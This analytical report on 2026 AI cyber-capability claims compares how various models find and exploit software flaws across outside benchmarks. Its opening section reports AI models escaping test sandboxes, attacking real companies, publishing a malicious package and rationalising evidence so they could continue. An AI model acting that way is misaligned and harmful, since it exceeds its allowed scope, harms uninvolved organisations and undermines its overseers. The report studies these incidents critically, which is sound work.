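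The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found of Claude models breaking into real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. All four happened in capture-the-flag tasks, where a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

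| Model | What it did | When there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Decided that it was in a simulation and continued |
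| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

These cases resemble the April test in that the models were told to break into something and went further than anyone intended. This time they harmed real companies, so it is little comfort that they were following instructions. The cases are weaker evidence of exceptional skill, because the models mostly used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI closely, was more concerned about the testing itself, calling it "a spectacularly risky business" (Willison, 2026).

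Anthropic at first described the three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September it withdrew much of that explanation, after re-running Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It traced this recklessness back to Mythos Preview, though its example was a search for users' credentials rather than the sandbox posts.

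This revision supports the critics who wanted more than Anthropic's summary in April. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. In April, it had explained the posts by saying that the model wanted to demonstrate its success. That is also a claim about a model's reasons, and readers had no log to check it against. In September, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by the testing organisation METR.

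It is harder to believe that these disclosures are publicity when they involve so many companies. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) covered similar cases, which Meta and Google confirmed. Some disclosures also came from outside the developer. Frontier Security revealed that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached the internet through a configuration flaw during tests in Britain, though it did no direct harm, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test, though the testers had deliberately given it internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

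The closest parallel to the April posts is the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, since in both cases a model put something potentially harmful on a public website. Anthropic reports that early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. But it published the package while trying to complete its assigned task, whereas the April task did not require the posts.

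## Yann LeCun's dismissal and the tests on small models

On 9 April 2026, two days after the Mythos announcement, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wrote on X: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion." He was replying to AISLE, a security company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. AISLE had just reported that small, cheap models could repeat much of the analysis in Anthropic's announcement. NewsX reproduced LeCun's post but wrongly described him as still holding the Meta job.

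LeCun's post blamed self-delusion, which is a sincere mistake, whereas Altman and Sacks suspected a sales method. The post doesn't name anyone, but Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun called Dario Amodei "completely deluded" in October. A critic can't establish a sincere mistake by arguing about motive, and has to show that the model can do less than its makers think or that other models can do as much. LeCun's post is too short to do either. NewsX credits him with the argument that smaller models could get similar results, but AISLE made that argument, so his dismissal depends on AISLE's tests.

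### LeCun's view of language models

LeCun thinks that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he described people who expect superintelligence from ever larger language models as "LLM-pilled" and hypnotised at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June, and called the industry's consensus "a bit of a delusion". Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in July he called such models a dead end. His company, AMI Labs, is building a rival kind of AI called world models, so he too has a commercial interest in the dispute.

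LeCun's general view of language models does not settle the question about Mythos Preview. He told the VivaTech audience that they are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. Finding flaws is close to coding, and a program that can break into a browser need not be intelligent in any broader sense. LeCun also said that language models spread knowledge but do not generate it. That is hard to reconcile with the zero-days, such as the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which nobody had described before Mythos Preview found it. If a small model can also find new flaws, that is a further problem for his view.

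LeCun did not always attribute the warnings to sincere error. In May he said people should ignore chief executives who warn of mass job losses, because they gain when their products seem powerful (Fortune, 2026). In June he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal. He also condemned the American block on foreigners' use of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5, comparing it to banning the printing press (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). Yet in October he told Forlini that warnings of human extinction were the worst marketing campaign imaginable, which contradicts Altman's charge that fear sells.

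On 22 November LeCun wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would stay in control. This accusation of deliberate hype differs from one of self-delusion. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, contrasts it with Amodei's statement in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The company wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests would not be a ban, but they could burden open models more, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

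According to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Cornell researchers scored the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a ten-point scale. A smaller version that OpenAI had already released scored 6.72, and the full version that it was withholding scored 6.91. AISLE argued that Mythos Preview, which was also withheld, similarly adds less than people think to what anyone can already use.

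### What AISLE tested

Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, described the tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a post the company published soon after the announcement. He divides AI security work into separate tasks. A system has to search a large body of code for places worth examining, recognise a flaw there, separate real flaws from false alarms, and write a fix. It may also build an exploit. Fort thinks Anthropic treated these tasks as one and so gave the impression that all of them need the strongest model.

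His main tests covered the recognition step. AISLE cut out the function, a self-contained piece of a program, that held the FreeBSD flaw. The function was about 60 lines of an operating system kernel of some 7.5 million. AISLE explained that the function handles network data and that the sender controls a certain length, then asked each model, in a single request, to assess the code for vulnerabilities. The models had no tools and could not run the code. For the OpenBSD flaw, the request also included a hint to think about wraparound, the out-of-range arithmetic that causes the flaw.

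All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The flaw is a well-known kind, in which a program copies incoming data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, even with the hint. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recovered the full chain of reasoning, and it suggested essentially the same fix OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2 recovered part of the chain. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios". Fort calls this pattern a jagged frontier, because a model that does well on one task can fail badly on another.

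AISLE also gave over 25 models a false-alarm test. It used a short program that seems to put a user's input straight into a database query, which would be a serious flaw, but discards the input first. Fort reports "something close to inverse scaling", meaning small models did better than large ones.

The full results only partly support this. GPT-OSS-20b answered correctly where the larger GPT-OSS-120b failed. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right three times out of three, while the smaller Flash version was never right, and OpenAI's o3 was more reliable than o4-mini. Opus 4.6, the strongest of the 13 Anthropic models, was the only one that was clearly correct. Many of the models were old because AISLE had first run this test in May 2025. The test did not include Mythos Preview.

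Fort wrote that the models' performance was an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He also wrote that AISLE was not denying that Mythos Preview was capable: "It almost certainly is to an outstanding degree." He objected that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive those abilities were. Much of the commentary that cited AISLE, including LeCun's five-word comment, left out these qualifications.

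AISLE has a commercial interest in the result. It has run its own flaw-finding system since mid-2025 and says the system has found more than 180 confirmed CVEs. Fort's conclusion that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model" is also an argument for buying AISLE's system. However, the company published its prompts and the models' full answers so others could check the work.

### The correction of 9 April

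On the day of LeCun's post, AISLE added a correction. A reader, Chase Brower, had given GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and repeated it with six models, three times each. The models flagged the faulty code in 18 of 18 runs but judged the repaired code safe in only 6 of 18. When wrong, they usually claimed that a length could be negative, which FreeBSD's definitions rule out.

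| Model | Saw the FreeBSD flaw | Judged the repaired code safe | AISLE's grade on OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |

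The count of six leaves out Gemma, which AISLE ran on the repaired code only once.

The correction makes the headline result of eight out of eight much less impressive. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have caught the FreeBSD flaw every time, and Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b gave that answer in every run on this function. Their correct descriptions of the real flaw count for something, but a maintainer could not tell from their verdicts alone whether the code needed fixing.

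The earlier example of false alarms had 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model that caught all ten. If that model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the sound functions, as in AISLE's test, instead of 5%, it would raise 6,660 false alarms (two-thirds of 9,990) along with its ten real finds. About one report in 667 would be real. At an hour per report, a reviewer would need more than three years of full-time work to check them all.

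The true rate could be very different, because all 18 runs on repaired code used the same function, which was an unusually hard example. A repaired function still looks much like the faulty one, while most sound functions contain nothing suspicious, so two-thirds is probably too high for ordinary code. The assumption that the model catches all ten flaws is optimistic, because it comes from tests of one easy flaw, with a request that told the models where to look.

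Fort did not think the correction hurt his argument. He wrote that the system around a model matters because it has to catch such errors. That is reasonable, but it means that settling the question requires testing a whole system, not just models on one function.

### AISLE's scanner

AISLE did so about a week later with nano-analyzer, a free program that goes through every file in a codebase. For each file, the program has a cheap model write a briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. It then sends a second request to look for flaws and uses further rounds to try to reject the false ones. By default, every step uses GPT-5.4-nano, which was OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time.

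Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes two experiments that are easy to confuse. One was a replay of the FreeBSD flaw, in which AISLE gave the scanner the single file that contained it, 1,653 lines long. Six models flagged the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and no longer reported it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of them had also taken the earlier test, so their results can be compared:

| GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B together | Function alone, one request | Whole file, with the scanner |
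|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Passed the repaired code | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The scanner made the models miss more and raise fewer false alarms, which is usually a good trade when most code is sound. However, Fort counted a run on the repaired file as correct if the model did not report this particular flaw, even if it raised other false alarms.

In the other experiment, the scanner went through the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed its checks. AISLE sorted them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 or 40 with coding assistants. Some were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file-sharing service confirmed one bug and began fixing it. AISLE also privately reported a memory error about 26 years old, and FreeBSD was still assessing its severity. All the weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

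Unlike the April tests, this was discovery from scratch. It shows that a very cheap model can find unknown bugs in a well-examined operating system, but not quite that the scanner would have brought the Mythos flaw to anyone's attention. Fort reasons that the scanner would have flagged the flaw because it treats each file separately. But the finding would also have had to rank among the 30 or 40, out of hundreds, that somebody read.

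Fort's price comparison is partly unfair. He is right that GPT-5.4-nano costs about a hundredth as much per token as Mythos Preview. But he also compares the cost of the replay with a price "in the tens of thousands of dollars", and Anthropic's published costs were for searching OpenBSD and FFmpeg without knowing where the flaws were. He acknowledges that nano-analyzer struggles with harder problems. It reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's main system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

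### Whole files and small pieces

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published on 17 April, disputes AISLE's first results. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and told them to find the vulnerability, with eight attempts per file. For OpenBSD, only one of the 40 attempts named the faulty function as its main finding, and for FreeBSD two did. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD function every time.

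The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the three parts of the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts. Even so, only four of the 40 answers contained all three parts, and one of those four concluded that the code was safe. Semgrep argues that AISLE got its results by describing how the flaw works, and that a flaw is easy to find once somebody has isolated it.

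Another security company, Vidoc Security, got a very different result with Opus 4.6, which found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* explains Vidoc's method, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Vidoc had the model plan how to divide a file into pieces, then ran a separate copy on each piece. For the FreeBSD file, this produced 42 pieces, with the flaw in the thirtieth. Each copy could look at other files to check a possible flaw.

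| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan, an encryption library | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL, an encryption library | Partial | Partial |

The Vidoc replication supports Fort on an important point, because Vidoc's system picked out the function automatically, at least within a file. AISLE had picked it out by hand, which critics could fairly call cheating. The result also partly fills a gap in Anthropic's April documents, which include no Opus 4.6 results for the OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches.

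Vidoc still chose the file knowing that it contained a flaw, and did not report how many false alarms came from the other 41 pieces of the FreeBSD file. It put the cost at under $30 per file. At $30 each, scanning the FreeBSD kernel's 35,000 files would cost about $1 million, so anyone using this method would have to choose files first, as Anthropic's scaffold did by ranking them.

In wolfSSL, the closest run noticed that the right piece of code lacked a check, but misunderstood which check was missing and what could go wrong. A maintainer might have fixed the wrong thing as a result. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the strongest public models of the time, so their successes are little evidence of what small models can do. Vidoc concludes in its article that defenders need a way to check and prioritise AI findings, and it sells a product for doing this.

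### A rerun on local models

The most careful check of AISLE's scanner was *System Over Model, Tested*, by a researcher who writes as clearbluejar. In that test, the scanner searched the part of FreeBSD that contained the flaw, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. It used two open-weight models, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

Both models missed the flaw at first. Google's Gemma 4 31B described a safety check that did not exist in the code. GPT-OSS-20b described the flaw correctly in one round of checking but gave uncertain answers in the other two, so the scanner dropped it. But when clearbluejar repeated the relevant steps, Gemma found the flaw in 17 of 17 further runs, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14. With this much variation, two or three runs are too few to show whether a model can find something, and most tests in this dispute used no more than three.

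False alarms were the more lasting problem. The first Gemma run left 30 findings from 50 files, and after reading them all, clearbluejar judged only one to be a real defect, unrelated to the Mythos flaw. At that rate, the kernel's 35,000 files would have produced about 21,000 findings, compared with AISLE's hundreds. Both results may be right, because the models were different and the 50 files handle network requests, where suspicious-looking code is common, but a buyer could not predict the workload from AISLE's figure.

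Then clearbluejar added a step in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the supposed flaw. This cut the 30 findings to five, and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to four. When clearbluejar gave the step a correct report of the FreeBSD flaw, it kept the report in all five trials. Because the model stayed the same, the improvement is good evidence for Fort's view that much of the performance comes from the system around the model. A person still had to check the remaining findings. All of this cost about $12. Clearbluejar teaches a paid course on such methods.

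### The developer who committed the OpenBSD flaw

Niels Provos, who had committed the flawed code to OpenBSD in November 1998, also published an account of his own test on the blog of APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Provos had built IronCurtain, an open-source system in which one AI agent directs several others and keeps a journal of what they have tried.

Provos ran an early version of the system on the old OpenBSD code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the flaw by reading the code, but the system did not run anything to confirm it. He then used Opus 4.6 directly and, "with some manual steering", got it to work out the exact trigger and crash a real copy of OpenBSD. This result is more complete than AISLE's or Vidoc's because the crash proves that the flaw is real. It was not an independent discovery, however, because Provos already knew which code contained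 the flaw.

Provos's later runs matter more because, after he improved the system, it found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. One was an 18-year-old memory flaw in a library that many internet services use. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, found the flaw and produced a test that confirmed it, both without human steering. Provos has withheld the projects' names until they can publish fixes, so for now readers have to take his findings on trust, much as they had to with Anthropic's claims in April.

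An investigation cost about $150 with Opus 4.6 and about $30 with Sonnet 4.6. GLM 5.1 cost roughly as much as Sonnet because it needed almost three times as many tokens. A smaller model that Provos tried could not run the system. He used the stronger Opus 4.7 to judge how serious GLM's finding was. He concludes that a system still needs a model of a certain minimum quality, but that open-weight models can now meet that minimum. GLM 5.1 has open weights, but it ran on Z.AI's own machines, so this was hardly a test of a small model.

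### AISLE's count of FreeBSD advisories

In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort counts three FreeBSD security advisories (public notices of repaired vulnerabilities) each for AISLE and Anthropic. Of the eight advisories FreeBSD published in April 2026, three credit AISLE and two credit Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, "using Claude". Anthropic's third is for the well-known file-sharing flaw, which FreeBSD published on 26 March. Fort included it to be fair, but his summary wrongly places all three of Anthropic's advisories in April.

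Maintainers accepted and repaired these flaws, so this is better evidence of AISLE's skill than any replay. Two of the three could be triggered over a network. But the companies' equal advisory counts over five weeks are a weak measure of their relative ability. Those counts depend on how much each company spent on FreeBSD and how quickly the project handled each report. Anthropic also said in April that more than 99% of its findings still had no patch. The two April credits name Claude without saying which version. Fort does not say which models AISLE's system used either, so the result cannot show what small models can do.

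### Anthropic's claims after these tests

None of this evidence weakens Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview finds serious flaws. Fort, who had commercial reasons to doubt it, wrote that such results "are real". But the tests do weaken the idea that only Mythos Preview could find these flaws. Several cheap models could find the FreeBSD flaw once the search had been narrowed, and Provos's results suggest that a good open-weight model can find previously unknown flaws that are fairly old and important. The evidence that other models can find subtle flaws is weaker. GPT-OSS-120b, which had a hint, was the only small model to recover the full OpenBSD chain, and nobody in these tests fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw.

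The small-model tests do not measure how far ahead Mythos Preview was, because nobody ran it on the same tasks. Semgrep's later *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* did include it, but covered only one kind of web flaw, in which a site lets a user open somebody else's records. Mythos found 13.9% of the flaws, and 80% of its reports were real. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% with nearly the same accuracy, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found 34.5% for $3.35 a run. Those two models are newer, so their results don't contradict what Anthropic said in April about earlier ones, but they show that a model that leads in finding one kind of flaw may not lead in finding another.

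These tests do not refute Anthropic's claim about exploits. AISLE asked seven models how somebody might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which defences were missing. Their answers were plausible, but AISLE never ran them, and no model found the step that Fort considered the most creative part of Anthropic's exploit. Fort wrote that this is where a Mythos-class model "genuinely separates" from the rest, though he expected tools to narrow the gap. Vidoc did not attempt the exploit. Even The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* says Mythos may keep an advantage in exploitation. In ExploitBench, the test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, every model could trigger the flaws it was given, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards an exploit, according to Anthropic.

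Fort replies that defenders rarely need exploits and mostly need to find, sort and repair flaws. Provos's experience counts partly against this. He found that running code to prove a flaw is the quickest way to rule out false alarms, which were the main weakness of the small models. Such a proof can be much less than a working attack, but a model that is good at building exploits should also be good at producing these proofs.

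The tests therefore affect only one reason for withholding Mythos Preview, which is its ability to find flaws. If attackers can already find many flaws with cheap models, keeping Mythos Preview from them protects less software than Anthropic implied. But the tests give no reason to think that Anthropic was deluded if the model's main danger is that it turns flaws into working exploits.

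## Controlled tests by outside evaluators

A few outside evaluators had access to Mythos Preview and gave it the same tasks they gave competing models. Their results partly address Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that independent experts had no way to check Anthropic's claims.

### The AI Security Institute's April evaluation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test.

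The first kind was the capture-the-flag task, which tests a single skill. AISI grades these tasks from beginner to expert, and Mythos Preview succeeded at the expert ones 73% of the time. No model had completed any of them before April 2025. The expert level is small, though, with only eight tasks in a 70-task version of the set that AISI used later.

The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to take full control of it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6, which never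 finished the attack.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck on the simulation's ordinary IT, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI allowed each attempt on a range up to 100 million tokens. A larger budget lets a model try more things and recover from more mistakes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the research paper behind the ranges, found that each doubling of computing effort adds about the same amount of progress. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could probably have succeeded in more than 3 of 10 attempts.

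In other ways the test was too easy. The network had no defenders watching it and no defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. A real security team might have stopped the attack long before the last step. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

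### Why both sides claimed the result

People who took Anthropic's warning seriously could point out that a machine had completed a 20-hour attack by itself for the first time, while sceptics could cite its seven failures, the lack of defenders in the test and its performance on the industrial range.

Some readers mistook the limits of the test for limits of the model. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* said AISI had found that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but AISI had not tested it on a hardened network. Anthropic, by contrast, cited the ranges as support in its May update without mentioning that the ranges were undefended.

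The model's lead also looked different on the two kinds of test. AISI described "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on the ranges. Both can be true because small differences in reliability compound over many steps, as they do in building an exploit. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each one right 96% of the time would finish 27% of its attempts, and one that managed 98% would finish 52%.

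### What ten attempts can settle

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With three successes, a standard method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is also less certain than "first model to solve it" suggests. Opus 4.6 had ten attempts too and finished none. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would go to Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten. The average number of steps is better evidence because it includes the failed attempts.

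An evaluator would need roughly 40 attempts per model to distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. AISI later put the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. At five times that price, 40 runs of Mythos Preview would cost around $17,000, less than Anthropic spent looking for flaws in OpenBSD.

### The May retest and GPT-5.5

AISI ran its April tests on a pre-launch version of Mythos. It then received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, and published its test results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

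| Model | Completed The Last Ones | 95% interval | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | Never |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 3 of 10 |

The intervals overlap substantially. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as 6 to 3 would appear more than a third of the time. The results on The Last Ones alone cannot show that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was better than GPT-5.5, or even better than the earlier checkpoint. Cooling Tower is further evidence that it was better, since only the newer checkpoint ever completed it.

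These results explain much of the argument over whether GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI points out that people who called the two models equal were often looking at scores for the early version of Mythos Preview, and that they were right about that version. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the partners in Project Glasswing had the stronger version.

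AISI's single-task tests were too easy to show which of the two models was better. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. In February it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than either trend predicted. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the budget.

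"Unprecedented" was therefore literally accurate in April, because no model had finished such an attack before. It was misleading if taken to mean a lasting lead, since a competitor equalled the first result on The Last Ones within weeks. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### XBOW's test on web applications

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, had early access to Mythos Preview at Anthropic's invitation. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how ten XBOW experts examined the model. In the main test, XBOW gave each model up to 80 actions to attack open-source web applications frozen at versions with known flaws. A model passed only if it proved that it could exploit the flaw.

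Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. XBOW found a smaller gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It preferred to plot the odds of success (hits divided by misses), which The Decoder puts at roughly 11 for Mythos Preview and 7.5 for GPT-5.5. The corresponding success rates are about 92% and 88%, a difference that looks larger when expressed as odds. Mythos Preview had about 30% fewer misses than GPT-5.5, and misses may matter more to a defender than hits.

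XBOW praised the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision" per token. But Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much as Opus's. When XBOW compared the models by estimated cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best, and Ziegler concluded that running GPT-5.5 for longer was often the better choice. Anthropic's May update quoted the praise and left out the finding on cost.

The model's judgement was also uneven. XBOW asked several models whether particular scripts were safe to run against a customer's site. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview tended to apply rules literally, while Opus considered their intent. It also overstated the practical importance of its findings, which makes it less useful for deciding what to fix first.

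XBOW also found that the models did worse without access to the live site than without the source code. XBOW sells live-site testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The finding is still plausible, because many flaws come from the way a site is set up and can't be seen in its code. XBOW didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to check the figures, and Epoch AI could not confirm anything further with the company.

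### ExploitGym

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos Preview produced 157 exploits, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. This was the clearest sign of a large improvement over Anthropic's earlier models. They also tested competitors' models, and GPT-5.5 produced 120 exploits.

In each task, the model receives a known flaw, an input that triggers it and a description. It must run unauthorised code and retrieve a secret as proof. AI judges then check whether it used the given flaw. Models often broke in through a different one, which does not count towards the main score. The researchers also repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on.

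| Model | Exploited the given flaw | Broke in by any route | Exploited the given flaw with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

Counting every break-in, Mythos Preview was only 8% ahead of GPT-5.5, but with defences on it had more than twice as many successes. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where it exploited 22 flaws to Mythos Preview's 12. Wang and colleagues consider the kernel the hardest of their three areas and an especially important sign of advanced skill.

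The fall in the last column is partly an effect of the method. The researchers retested each model only on tasks it had already solved, so its count could only fall or stay the same, and some of the failures on the second attempt may have been chance. Most of the fall is probably real, because the defences are designed to block these attacks.

When the limit was raised from two hours per task to six, Mythos Preview was still finding more exploits at the end, while Opus 4.6 had made nearly all its progress in the first half hour. XBOW's advice to give a cheaper model more time may work on web applications, but extra time would not have let Opus 4.6 match Mythos Preview on these tasks.

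Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials and supported the development of ExploitGym. Two Anthropic researchers are among the paper's authors, along with people from OpenAI and Google. The academic authors designed the benchmark and the method.

The tests also differed between models in two small ways. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues wrote that all models received identical prompts. Mythos Preview's runs also had only a Claude model as judge, while most of the others had a second judge from OpenAI. When the researchers compared the judges with human experts, the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that had used a different flaw. At that rate, Mythos Preview would have been credited with about five successes too many, far fewer than its lead of 37. The effect of the extra instructions is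 harder to estimate.

ExploitGym is also relevant to a common argument against the April warning, that GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable as Mythos and its public release caused no disaster. The researchers had tested GPT-5.5 with its safeguards off. When they turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the model took any action. The public therefore could not simply use GPT-5.5 as the researchers had. A determined attacker might do better, since the researchers used ordinary requests and did not try to trick the filters.

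### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far a model gets in exploiting a flaw, not just whether it succeeds. The test used 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with all its normal defences on. The scale has 16 rungs, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A program checks each rung, so the result does not depend on an AI judge. Every model had three attempts of up to 300 turns at each flaw, and its best result counted.

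Mythos Preview reached the top with 18 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic's figure of 21 also includes successes from a second set of runs, in which the software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. None of the eight public models reached the top in either set. GPT-5.5 reached it with one flaw, and only when run in OpenAI's own coding tool.

These numbers are large enough to settle the comparison, because the 95% intervals for 18 of 41 (about 30% to 59%) and 0 of 41 (below 9%) don't overlap. The V8 tasks in ExploitGym fit the same pattern. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 38 to 27 with defences off and by 17 to 3 with defences on. Its advantage was mainly in getting past the protections of a well-defended program, where Davi Ottenheimer had concluded that it fails.

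Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, four times as much as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had no successes in 123 attempts under the standard set-up, so there is little reason to think it would have succeeded if given four attempts for the same money.

ExploitBench covers one program, and the models received the official patch, which shows where the flaw is. It therefore tests how well a model can attack people who are slow to install updates, not whether it can find a new way into Chrome. Anthropic supported this benchmark too and gave the researchers access under a collaboration agreement.

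In June, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the earlier trend and that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. By that estimate, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 at building exploits equaled four or five months of progress at the earlier rate.

### Open-weight models by July

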